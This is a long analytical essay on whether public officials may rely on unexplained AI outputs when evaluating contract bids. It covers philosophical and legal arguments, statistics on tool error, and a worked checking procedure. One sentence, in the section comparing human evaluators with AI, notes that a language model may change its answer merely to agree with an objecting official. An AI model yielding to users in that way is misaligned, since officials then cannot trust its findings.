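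British records also describe tools rather than individual awards. To understand an award, a bidder depends on the assessment summary and on the authority's duty under the Procurement Act 2023 to keep records that explain important decisions, generally for three years. The authority decides what is sufficient to explain a decision, so it could keep a clear account of B's score and discard the AI report behind it. B could then read a full public description of the tool and a full explanation of its own score without learning whether the tool had produced that score.

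## Can proven reliability stand in for an explanation?

A losing bidder may never find out how an AI tool rated its bid, and the agency may not know either. The agency could defend the rating by saying it had tested the tool on hundreds of past bids and found it nearly always right. Several philosophers and legal scholars think a record like that can justify relying on outputs nobody can explain. Others think a government owes people reasons, however accurate its tools are.

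### The case for trusting a tested tool

Doctors sometimes rely on treatments that no one can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood. The philosopher Alex John London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long favored removing as much breast tissue as possible on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, but clinical trials later showed that the theory was wrong.

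London argues that a hospital should use a tool only for the specific tasks on which tests have confirmed its accuracy. It should compare the tool with existing care first and keep auditing it afterwards. An agency that followed this advice might approve a tool for finding gaps in staffing plans and forbid its use for anything else.

The argument has critics even in medicine. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that insisting on interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that this preference is reason enough for designers to build interpretable systems. A contracting officer has a further reason to prefer an interpretable system, because someone may challenge the award.

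London's examples show that people rely on unexplained things, but not why a good record should justify a belief. Durán and Formanek (2018) offer a theory in *Grounds for trust*. They write about computer simulations, such as models of epidemics, which run through far more steps than a person could check. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

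Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. If a person believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it, the belief is justified, even though the person cannot follow the calculation. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. On this view, if a reliable tool reported that B's plan lacks night cover, an official could be justified in believing it for that reason.

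The theory requires more than a high test score. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability: checks that the software works as designed and matches the real world, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself. They also require reasons to trust the methods used to establish reliability, so a vendor's claim of 98% accuracy would not be enough without an account of how the vendor measured it.

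Agreement between models is hard to use as evidence in bid evaluation because it counts only if the models differ in structure. Running one language model 25 times would not meet this condition. Using two different language models may not meet it either, since the ones Sandström and Thelwall tested agreed with each other more than with the experts.

An official may be justified in believing an output and still not meet the law's requirements. Coglianese and Lehr (2019) argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that American law requires far less than total transparency from agencies. They think an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's "purpose, design, and basic functioning", and they are optimistic that agencies could do this even for algorithms that replace human judgment.

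Algorithms have helped officials choose which restaurants to inspect and which tax returns to audit. These are easier cases than a contract award because a person investigates before anyone faces a penalty. For that kind of choice, it may be enough to show that the tool finds problems more often than random selection would. But an award decision must compare the bids under the published criteria. An agency could fully describe the tool's purpose and design without explaining why one bidder's plan was better than another's.

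*Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* also gives a less optimistic account of the law. It finds "pockets of significant misalignment" between administrative law and the accountable use of algorithmic tools.

### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate describes a group of cases, and B wants to know about its own. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 findings from a tool:

| Where the tool found the information | Findings | Wrong | Success rate |
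|---|---|---|---|
| Tables on one page | 960 | 4 | 99.6% |
| Tables that run over two pages | 40 | 16 | 60% |
| All tables | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

If B's staffing table runs over two pages, the agency could truthfully cite an overall success rate of 98% when the rate for such tables is 60%. Once it knows about the problem, it can report separate rates for proposals with and without such tables. But B's plan may also use an unusual abbreviation or put the night shift in a footnote, and no test can cover every combination of such features.

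A success rate also gives B nothing specific to dispute. If the agency says that B's plan schedules nobody overnight, B can point to the overnight shift on the second page. If the agency says only that its tool is usually right, which it could say to every bidder the tool marked down, B can do little more than reply that this might be one of the exceptions.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues on moral grounds that people need "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to influence rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. One of her examples is a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C. used to evaluate teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. An accurate tool reduces the number of mistakes, but it doesn't help anyone correct the ones that remain.

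She asks only that decision-makers state the rule they applied and the main reasons it was appropriate, and that people have free access to experts who can help them use that information. She doesn't require decision-makers to trace every calculation. Australia's welfare agency, for example, looked for overpaid benefits with an algorithm that spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal or irregular work received false debt notices. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing exactly how the algorithm had handled their own case.

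For very complex tools, Vredenburgh would sometimes accept a simplified description that is only approximately true. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that approximations can help doctors justify decisions informed by AI. Rudin's objection still applies, because a simplified account may be wrong about the case in dispute. Learning that the tool often misreads long tables would help B more than a neat but inaccurate explanation of B's rating.

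Vredenburgh's right less clearly covers companies bidding for contracts. She limits it to institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, and B can sell its services elsewhere. She also allows looser explanations where an institution distributes benefits instead of harms, as long as competitors are equally able to understand what it wants. Published award criteria already give bidders much of that understanding. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

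Lazar's argument in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) fits contracting better. He thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the person a decision affects. Citizens authorize officials to act for them, so they must be able to tell whether those officials stayed within their powers and followed the rules. An official who awards a contract spends public money in the citizens' name, so taxpayers would have a claim to know why the government paid $3 million more for A, even if B had no complaint.

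For Lazar, good results cannot replace this kind of accountability, just as a wise and kind dictator is still a dictator. He also argues that someone who follows a horoscope in every decision and does well by chance governs their own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. The comparison is slightly unfair because a tested tool does not succeed by luck, but an official who pays more for A without knowing why is in a similar position, even if the tool is excellent.

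In reply to London's medical argument, Lazar says patients can accept an unexplained treatment because trials can measure whether it works, they have good reason to trust their doctors, and their doctors want them to recover. These conditions are often missing when governments use algorithms. In a competition, the agency wants the best contractor and B wants the contract, so B has little reason to trust the agency's tests.

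### Are human evaluators any less opaque?

Requiring an explanation may be asking more of software than anyone asks of people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument that, because opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI.

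There is good evidence that human judgment is unreliable. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai describe well-documented errors and biases in public administration, some from individual thinking and some from group decisions. In the British grant reviews that Thelwall and colleagues studied, reviewers' scores correlated only weakly. If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers would agree on which of two applications was better only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Members of the same funding panel would agree about 63% of the time.

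Bid evaluators may agree more than this because they apply criteria written for a single purchase. Outsiders can't easily tell, because a board's consensus rating can hide disagreements among its members. Disagreement also doesn't always mean that the reasoning is opaque, since two reviewers may openly value different things. But when a rating depends heavily on who gives it, the written reasons are probably incomplete.

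Poor explanations from people don't make opaque software acceptable, because an agency can demand better reasons from both. The Army lost *Eleit* because its file explained the ratings too poorly, and showing that human evaluators often write poor explanations would not have helped. The comparison with people also assumes that the software performs at least as well as they do. The Psychologist, discussing research that defends "inscrutable yet more accurate" algorithms, stresses the words "yet more accurate". The published evidence doesn't establish that current tools meet that condition in bid evaluation.

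Shared software can also repeat the same error across many decisions, which is a reason to be stricter with it than with human evaluators. Suppose a small firm writes unusually formatted bids, and each of five evaluation boards has a 20% chance of misreading them. If the boards err independently, the chance that all five misread the firm's bids is about 1 in 3,000. If they all rely on one tool, and there is a 20% chance that the tool misreads that format every time, the chance is 1 in 5. Lazar makes a similar point about criminal justice, where one company's design choices can affect decisions across many jurisdictions. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher transparency standards for algorithms in some situations.

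Being able to question human evaluators is less of an advantage than it sounds, though their defenders usually cite it, along with being able to hold them responsible. A protester rarely gets to cross-examine an evaluator, because GAO and the courts mostly review the written record. An evaluator whose colleague asks why a gap is "significant" may give a reason she thought of later. Software also allows some tests that people do not, because an evaluator can't forget a remark she has read. If the agency saved the right version of the tool, it could delete the remark that B "let us down", run the tool fifty more times and see whether the rating improved.

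Still, a good question can improve the evaluation without revealing what caused the first rating. An evaluator who rereads B's plan may find the second page and withdraw the weakness. A language model may also change its answer when an official objects, but perhaps only because models tend to agree with their users.

The argument from responsibility is stronger, because a high success rate does not identify anyone who made the decision. An agency can retrain or remove an evaluator, as the Army did with the chair of the board in the Oak Grove competition. It can also cancel a vendor's contract, but the vendor never judged B's bid and cannot decide whether night cover is worth $3 million.

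A government can explain a decision without knowing what went on in an official's mind. Lazar says it can show which procedures officials followed, what evidence and reasons they used, whether they treated similar cases alike, and who had authority to decide. An agency could apply the same standard to decisions made with or without AI.

### Sixty tests without an error

The easiest outputs to test are findings that evaluators can check against the bid, and an agency can do this with findings from past competitions. But even if it checked 60 findings and all were correct, a tool that makes occasional mistakes could have produced the same result by luck.

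If the true error rate is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of no errors in 60 tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. To find the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

If the tool makes no errors in 60 tests, the agency can say with 95% confidence that it is wrong in no more than about 5% of cases. At any error rate above 4.9%, the tool would get all 60 right less than 5% of the time. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* tests without an error. To bring the limit down to 1%, the agency would need about 300 tests without an error. If it found one error in 60, the limit would rise to about 7.7%.

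An error rate of 5% can matter a great deal in a single competition. If the tool produces 40 findings about the bids, we would expect two to be wrong, with an 87% chance of at least one error. Even at an error rate of 1%, that chance would be about a third. If the tool passed sixty tests without an error, that would be good evidence that it is useful, but it would not do much to show that every finding in the board's report is true.

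The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If all 60 findings came from three bids, a tool that read those three well could get every finding right. In the worst case, where the findings from each bid are either all right or all wrong, the agency has in effect run only three tests, and the upper limit on the error rate is 63%.

The tests must also represent the work the tool will do, and a test of one model provides little evidence about its replacement. Checking the tool's findings doesn't show what it missed, so the agency also needs to test it on bids with known gaps, ideally including the kinds that matter most in the new competition.

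### Waiting for predictions to come true

A prediction takes longer to test, and the agency may never learn whether it was right. Suppose a tool rates 60 of 200 bidders as having a high risk of missing deadlines, and the agency awards contracts to only five of those 60. Two years later, two of the five have missed deadlines. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among such firms runs from about 5% to 85%, so the agency can't tell whether the high-risk group is ordinary or very unreliable.

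The five firms may also be unusual, because the agency presumably had a good reason to choose them despite the warning. Records from other agencies could show how some of the losing firms performed elsewhere, but on different work. Lazar describes the same difficulty with defendants whom judges keep in jail because an algorithm predicts they will reoffend. Nobody can observe whether those defendants would have reoffended if released. Also, by the time a long contract ends, the vendor may have replaced the model that made the prediction.

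An accurate prediction can also mislead. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment helped them survive. London points out that the model correctly predicted who would die under normal practice, but was a poor guide to who needed care. Similarly, an agency might supervise weak contractors so closely that they deliver on time. A tool trained on those records could rate such firms as safe, and the agency might then stop supervising them.

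### Agreeing with past evaluators

No later outcome can show whether an evaluative judgment was correct, so an agency will probably test the tool by comparing its ratings with those of past evaluation boards. High agreement may only mean that the tool copies the boards' habits. Suppose the incumbent won 70 of the last 100 competitions. A tool that always recommended the incumbent would agree with the boards 70% of the time without reading any bids. If the boards had favored incumbents unfairly, a tool that corrected the bias would score worse on this test.

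Rewording a bid can still reveal that a tool's judgments are inconsistent, but it might not catch a tool that undervalues night cover every time. Past ratings may not help either, because a breakdown at 2 a.m. is far more serious at some sites than at others.

### What a good record allows an official to do

The reliability argument is strongest for findings that can be checked, but officials usually need it least there because they can check the findings themselves. If one finding could decide an award, an evaluator can open B's staffing plan and look. A tested tool is more useful when there are too many small points to check by hand, such as missing forms in 2,000 research proposals. The agency could reasonably let the tool sort those proposals and accept a few mistakes, as long as a person checked each proposal again before rejecting it.

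According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability provides "defeasible reasons" to use an output in action and further deliberation. A reason is defeasible if other evidence can defeat it. When B points to the night shift on page two, the tool's excellent record no longer gives the official any reason to believe the shift is missing.

A high risk score, like a corruption flag, can justify a closer look at B only if the agency has some evidence that the tool's predictions are better than guesswork. Even then, it does not justify rejecting B. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman similarly finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every unexplained medical AI tool.

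For evaluative judgments, even a tool that always agreed with past boards could at most suggest a view for the official to consider.

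## What should an official check before acting on an opaque output?

An official can use an AI tool's record to judge how closely to check an output, but must still decide whether to include a finding such as "B's staffing plan lacks night cover" in the award decision. American and British guidance covers parts of the procedure for making that decision, although most of it is written for people who build or buy AI systems, or who make decisions about individuals. Procurement law adds a few steps, and the rest can be inferred from evidence on how tools and evaluators make mistakes.

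### What existing guidance asks

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a framework for agencies that use AI and for the auditors who check them. GAO was still recommending it in February 2026. The part on human supervision is the most relevant to bid evaluation. Under the framework, an agency should decide how much supervision a tool needs based on its purpose and the consequences of a mistake. Auditors should then check how the agency divides work between people and the tool, and whether the tool gives people "accurate and interpretable information".

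GAO also passes on an expert forum's suggestion that when an agency cannot test a tool well enough, it can rely on the tool less, supervise it more closely, or redesign it to make it easier to test. The framework doesn't define "well enough", so two agencies could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) was written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute. Under its principles, an explainable system gives reasons for its outputs, its users can understand those reasons, and the reasons reflect how it produced the output. The system also has "knowledge limits", meaning it answers only under the conditions it was designed for and only when its confidence is high enough.

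A system that identifies birds is outside its limits when it is shown an apple or a photograph of a bird that is too blurry to identify. In both cases it should report the problem instead of naming a species. Similarly, a tool that reviews bids should distinguish "there is no night cover" from "the tool found no night cover". If B's annex is a scanned table that the software can't read, it should report "Annex C unreadable". An agency can test for this by giving the tool an old bid with one damaged file and checking whether the report mentions it.

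Phillips and colleagues accept that some AI systems don't need explanations, and their principles don't cover how people use a system once it is in service. So an official could receive a clear and accurate explanation and still have no guidance on whether to act on the system's output.

British guidance pays more attention to the person who receives the output. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published it with the Alan Turing Institute in May 2020 (Hackston, *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*, 2021). ICO's *Task 5* covers training for staff who act on AI results. Staff should compare a result with the other information they have, consider how it applies to the particular case, and give reasons that the people affected can assess. The training should address distrust of AI as well as overreliance. ICO notes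 that staff may go along with a system because they worry they could be liable if they disagree with it. A contracting officer who overrides a risk warning could easily have the same worry, because people will remember the warning if the supplier fails.

ICO's *Part 2* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code, for decisions about individuals that involve personal data. ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* says the guidance is under review because of a data law passed in 2025. ICO published newer draft guidance in March 2026, but Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) explains that this draft concerns automated decisions about individuals. Neither the existing guidance nor the draft is aimed at evaluators who rate companies' bids.

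Official guidance on AI in procurement mostly covers situations other than officials acting on AI recommendations. The UK government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement*, a policy note from February 2025, is mostly about the use of AI to write bids, and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins finds little in it about evaluation. Procurement Journey, a Scottish guide for public buyers, tells them to treat bidders who used AI the same as those who didn't, and refers buyers who use AI to general civil-service guidance. Buying for Victoria, the Australian state's guide, covers purchases of AI and suppliers' use of it.

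The newest American rules also concern purchases of AI. GSA's contract clause, effective October 19, 2026, applies only when the government is buying AI, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes mandatory Defense Department guidance on contracts for language models. These rules could still help an evaluator indirectly. The GSA clause requires language models supplied to the government to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete, which is close to NIST's idea of knowledge limits. The Defense Department's guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect output, though that may be too slow for a live competition.

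| Guidance | Status | What it leaves to the official |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Current but voluntary | How much supervision and testing is enough |
| Phillips and colleagues | Voluntary technical report | Whether to act on an output |
| ICO | Good practice for decisions about individuals; under review | How to apply it to companies' bids |
| UK Government | Policy note, mostly about bidders' use of AI | Nearly everything about evaluation |
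| GSA and Defense Department rules | In force for purchases of AI | What to do with a tool's findings about a bid |

The OMB memorandum on high-impact AI binds most civilian agencies, but an agency can argue that it doesn't cover bid evaluation. The most specific advice is unofficial. George Mason University recommends recording what the tool produced, what evaluators accepted or rejected, and how they reached their conclusions. Mondaq's *Can Local Governments In Western Australia Use AI To Assess Tenders* advises councils that they must be able to show that they assessed bids strictly under the stated criteria and that qualified people were entirely responsible for the outcome.

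### Seven steps

An official can combine this advice with the law and the research into a procedure for each AI output that might affect an award.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the kind of output | Inferred from the evidence on errors |
| 2. Tie it to a published criterion | Procurement law |
| 3. Record your own view first | Inferred from experiments on AI advice |
| 4. Trace each claim to the bid | Guidance from ICO, advice from George Mason University |
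| 5. Look for what the tool missed | Inferred from tests with planted flaws |
| 6. Treat every bidder alike | Procurement law, guidance from Procurement Journey |
| 7. Adopt the finding, investigate it or set it aside | The duty of independent judgment; advice from George Mason University on records |

**The agency should identify the kind of output**, which it can usually do from the tool's instructions before anyone opens a report. The kind depends on what the output claims, however modest the tool sounds. George Mason University lists summarizing proposals among the lower-risk uses of AI, but in its own hypothetical case, a summary that leaves out a bidder's technical advantages leads to a protest. When a line combines several claims, such as "Significant weakness: no night cover, high risk of missed deadlines", the evaluator should deal with each claim separately.

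The evaluator ties the claim to a published criterion by finding the part of the solicitation that makes it relevant. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) warns that language models may emphasize themes that were never in the criteria, and that this is among the most common and successful grounds for protest. If the output lists A's environmental policy as a strength but the solicitation never mentions the environment, the evaluator should not count it, even if the claim is accurate. An official could probably consider staff turnover, even if the solicitation does not name it, because it has enough to do with staffing.

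Before seeing the AI report, the evaluator should write down a provisional rating for each of the most important criteria, with reasons, because people who decide first tend to follow wrong advice less often. A colleague can hold the report until then. Changing a rating afterwards may well be right, but the evaluator should keep both versions and note the reason for the change.

**The evaluator should trace each claim to the bid.** One page can confirm that something is present, but confirming that something is missing requires a search. To confirm that B has no night cover, the evaluator should look through the staffing table, annexes, organization chart and price sheets, searching for "third shift" and "2200–0600" as well as "night". Comparing the files the tool processed with those B submitted takes a minute and could reveal a missed annex. Favorable claims need the same care because,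 according to Mondaq, bidders may tailor their responses to an AI, for example to make their finances look stronger. The evaluator should therefore check the figures as well as the bidder's description of them.

Evaluators should check whether the tool's report left out anything important. They can compare it with their own notes and ask why something they noticed is missing. They can also read a few sections of each bid closely without the report. If the report leaves out important points from these sections, they should read more.

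**Officials should treat every bidder alike.** The tool should assess all the bids with the same version and instructions, and officials should check its findings equally for each bidder. Evaluators who search B's annexes for a missing shift but accept the report's favorable account of A have either helped B more or scrutinized A less. The simplest rule is to check every strength and weakness on the most important criteria for every bidder.

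**An official can adopt a finding, investigate it or set it aside.** To adopt a finding, the official restates it with a page reference and explains why it matters for this contract. If the bid doesn't settle the question, the official decides who will investigate and how. An official who sets a finding aside should note the reason and keep the report, because a court may still treat it as part of the record, as one did in *TRAX*. National Law Review suggests that losing bidders ask how officials checked AI outputs against the proposals and the solicitation, and an official who followed these steps would already have the answer on file.

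A good test of such a file is whether an agency could, within a week and without advance warning, produce a record and an explanation of a single decision from six months ago. In *Evaluating contract bids with AI?*, David Smalley proposes this test. He works for Seekr, a defense AI company with a commercial interest in the subject, but an agency can apply the test without buying anything.

### The night shift is in an annex

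Suppose the evaluator compares the file lists and finds that the tool never opened Annex C of B's bid. Page 3 of the annex lists two technicians on site from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. every night. The tool's finding is false, but the evaluator has more to check before telling the source selection authority.

The official should check whether the annex counts. If the solicitation states that evaluators will ignore pages over a limit, and the annex is over it, relying on the annex would be unfair to A. The official should also check whether B's price includes the night technicians' wages. If it doesn't, B may have made a mistake or may not intend to provide the shift. The official could ask B to clarify what it has already offered, but if B is allowed to add a shift, the other bidders still in contention would need a chance to revise their bids too.

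Suppose the annex counts and the price includes the shift. Both bids then cover the night, and the board has recorded no other important difference between them. Nothing in the file justifies paying $3 million more for A, so B should win. The official might be tempted to look for another reason to prefer A, such as its more experienced managers. A real advantage noticed late can still count, but the board should compare both firms' managers again, and the official should ask why nobody mentioned the difference earlier.

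The entry in the award decision could be short:

> According to an AI report dated March 4, B's staffing plan lacks night cover. I have set that finding aside because Annex C, page 3, of B's proposal lists two technicians on site from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. every night, and B's price includes them. The tool did not process Annex C. Evaluators have since read every annex in both proposals. Both plans provide staff at all hours, and I see no other advantage in A's proposal that is worth an additional $3 million, so I select B.

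The sentence about reading every annex is there because a tool that skipped one of B's files may have skipped one of A's.

### There really is no night cover

In the other version, the evaluator finds no night-shift staff for B in the table, the annexes or the price sheets. The finding is true, but the official still has to decide what kind of flaw it is. If the solicitation made on-site night staff a mandatory term, B's bid may be ineligible, whatever its other strengths. If the solicitation instead treats the level of night cover as a point of comparison, the board was right to call the gap a weakness.

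The official must explain why night cover is worth $3 million at this site. The law doesn't require a calculation, but a rough one can help. If the contract runs for five years, A costs $600,000 more per year. If the site had 12 equipment failures at night last year, the government would pay about $50,000 more for each one that A's staff could deal with before morning. That might be worth it if a failure can ruin a month-long experiment, but not if the equipment only heats offices.

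The same true finding could therefore support either bidder. If the site's log showed one minor failure at night in five years, the official could accept that B lacks night cover and still choose B, as long as the decision respected the greater weight of staffing. Suppose the log shows 12 failures and that two of them ruined experiments:

> B's proposal schedules no staff between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (pages 41–42; evaluators found no night shift in the annexes or price sheets). A schedules two technicians for those hours (page 37). The site had 12 equipment failures at night last year, and two of them destroyed experiments. Under B's plan, such repairs would wait until morning. Staffing is more important than price in this competition, and I consider prompt repairs at night worth A's additional $3 million, so I select A. An AI report also identified the gap, and two evaluators confirmed it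 from the proposal.

This entry replaces the tool's "high risk of missed deadlines" with facts about the site, and it doesn't use the word "significant". The agency could delete the last sentence without changing the reasons for the award, but the sentence belongs there so that reviewers know the AI report existed and how officials checked it.

### A high-risk score that nobody can explain

Suppose firm E has the best bid in another competition, but a commercial tool gives the firm a risk score of 87 out of 100, which the vendor labels "high". The vendor won't explain the score, and because the score is a prediction, the official can't tell from E's bid whether it is right.

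An official would need grounds to reject E. Under the codified FAR, a contracting officer who finds a firm unfit for a contract must sign a determination stating the basis for that finding. If E is a small business, the question then goes to the Small Business Administration, which can decide that E is fit. EU law lists the grounds on which an authority may exclude a bidder, which include serious failures on an earlier public contract that led to its termination or a similar sanction, but do not include a high score.

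An official who sees only "E scored 87" can't tell whether the number reflects late deliveries, a lawsuit, or the fact that E is only three years old. Any score given without an explanation has this problem.

Like a corruption flag, the score can still justify an inquiry. Suppose 10% of comparable suppliers fail, and the tool gives high scores to 70% of those that fail and 20% of those that don't. Of every 100 suppliers, 7 that fail and 18 that don't would get high scores. A high score therefore raises the probability of failure from 10% to 28%, so E will probably still perform well.

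The official could ask the vendor for the records behind the score, since a vendor that guards its formula may still share the data. The official should also ask whether the tool ever returns no score because it has too little information about a firm. If it always returns a score and E has completed only two contracts, E's score may be well outside the tool's knowledge limits. Meanwhile, the agency can check its own performance records, call E's past customers and ask E about anything damaging that turns up.

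Suppose the inquiry reveals that another agency terminated a contract with E last year. If such terminations appear in the records of 30% of failing firms and 3% of sound ones, the termination multiplies the odds of failure by ten. But the tool may have given E a high score because of the termination, so an official who cites both may be counting the same fact twice. If nearly every firm with a recent termination gets a high score, whether or not it later fails, the score adds almost nothing, and the odds of failure are about 10:9, or 53%. Multiplying the effects of the termination and the score would wrongly give odds of 35:9, or about 80%.

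The termination would be a much better basis for the decision than the score because E can respond to it. If the official confirms that E missed 9 of 15 deliveries and still has the same managers and suppliers, the official might reasonably find E unfit without relying on the score. But if E can show that the other agency canceled the contract because of budget cuts, the termination is no longer a reason to doubt E.

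If the inquiry finds nothing, the entry could read:

> A commercial tool gave E a high risk score, but the vendor did not supply the records behind it. We reviewed E's last eight contracts and found no late deliveries or terminations, and E's accounts show adequate funds. I have not counted the score against E.

Evidence that the tool is accurate might justify a longer inquiry. For the score itself to count in the award, the agency would need to include it in a published criterion, let bidders see and correct the data, and show that the score predicts performance on similar contracts. The official would still have to explain how much the score affected the award. DoD's published supplier scores meet only some of these conditions.

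### Does checking cost more time than the tool saves?

The U.S. Army's *S3COE team adopts FAST TRACK tool for better source selection efficiency* says that FAST TRACK compares a solicitation with the proposals to identify strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and observations, and significantly reduces evaluation time. But someone has to check the resulting list. If a report contains 120 findings and each takes 10 minutes to check, the whole list takes 20 hours.

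Whether the tool still saves time depends on what evaluators would do without it. Suppose an unaided evaluation takes 60 hours and checking all 120 of the tool's findings takes 20. If evaluators read everything before seeing the findings and then check them all, the total rises to 80 hours. If they read only the most important sections first, which takes 20 hours, the total is 40. That is 20 hours less than an unaided evaluation, but they read less of each bid, so they are more likely to overlook a strength that the tool missed.

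Tools that give exact page references can make checking faster. An evaluator might need three minutes instead of ten to check a claim that a bid contains something. References help much less with claims that something is missing, because the evaluator still has to search the rest of the bid.

Agencies can also check selectively. Suppose 20 of the 120 findings could affect a rating or the choice of winner. Evaluators check all 20, and then a random sample of 25 from the other 100. That is 45 findings, or seven and a half hours. If four of the 100 minor findings are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

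$$\frac{\binom{96}{25}}{\binom{100}{25}} = \frac{75 \cdot 74 \cdot 73 \cdot 72}{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98 \cdot 97} \approx 0.31$$

The sample therefore has a 69% chance of revealing at least one error. If it does, evaluators should look for a cause, such as a missed annex, and check every finding the same cause could have affected. This is a reasonable compromise for minor points.

Sampling is unsafe for any finding that could decide the award. Suppose the agency checks a random 30 of the 120 findings, and the only false one is the claim about B's night cover. The sample has a 75% chance of missing it. The agency could then report that every finding it checked was correct and still choose the wrong bidder.

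Checking only a sample of the findings that would eliminate a bidder is also unsafe, because nobody is likely to read that bid again. To find what the tool missed, evaluators have to sample the bids themselves, since an omission leaves no finding to check. They should choose sections at random, read them without the report, and then note what the report left out. They should do this for every bidder, because a tool might process one firm's format well and another's badly.

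An official can't always tell in advance which findings will be decisive. A minor remark about A's training program may become important once the official compares the two firms. After drafting the award decision, the official should therefore list every finding the draft cites and make sure someone has checked each one. In the invented competition, checking a handful of findings at ten minutes each would take less than an hour.

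Besides preparing the file for a protest, the checks prevent the government from paying $3 million for an advantage that doesn't exist. That makes them worth doing even though most awards never face a protest and, as Smalley notes, protests have been declining for a decade. But for a small purchase where two bids differ by $2,000, twenty hours of checking could easily cost more than the mistake, and it would be better to use a simpler tool or none.

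### When to redo the evaluation

Most errors don't require a new evaluation. If the report gets the number of B's daytime supervisors wrong and no rating depends on it, evaluators can correct the record and explain why the error makes no difference.

If the error affects a rating or the choice of winner, correcting the sentence isn't enough. In the annex version of the example, the board has to redo its rating of B's staffing, and the official has to redo the tradeoff. Because the tool skipped a file, evaluators also have to check whether it skipped files in other bids. They may not need to reconsider past performance or price if people read the documents behind those ratings themselves.

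Evaluators need to redo a whole criterion if the method was unfair, even if no single finding is clearly false. The method could be unfair because the tool counted something outside the published criteria, or because someone changed its instructions after it had assessed half the bids. Running the corrected tool on all the bids would fix the inconsistent reports, but evaluators would still have to reread the bids to redo any ratings they had already taken from the old reports.

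The most serious case is a board that copied its findings from the AI report without reading the bids. The findings may be mostly right, but no official has judged the bids, so the agency should evaluate them again. Ideally, it would use new evaluators who haven't seen the report, since the report could influence even people who try to disregard it. If the agency can't find new evaluators, the original ones should at least record a new assessment of each bid, with page references, before comparing it with their earlier findings. The agency should re-evaluate the bids in the same way if it has lost the AI report and the board's notes don't show where its findings came from.

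An agency should do this before the award if it can. GAO generally gives less weight to judgments that an agency first makes in response to a protest, because by then the agency has a winner to defend. A new evaluation is also worth little if its purpose is to justify the old result. In the annex version of the example, officials who redo the evaluation honestly have to be willing to award the contract to B.
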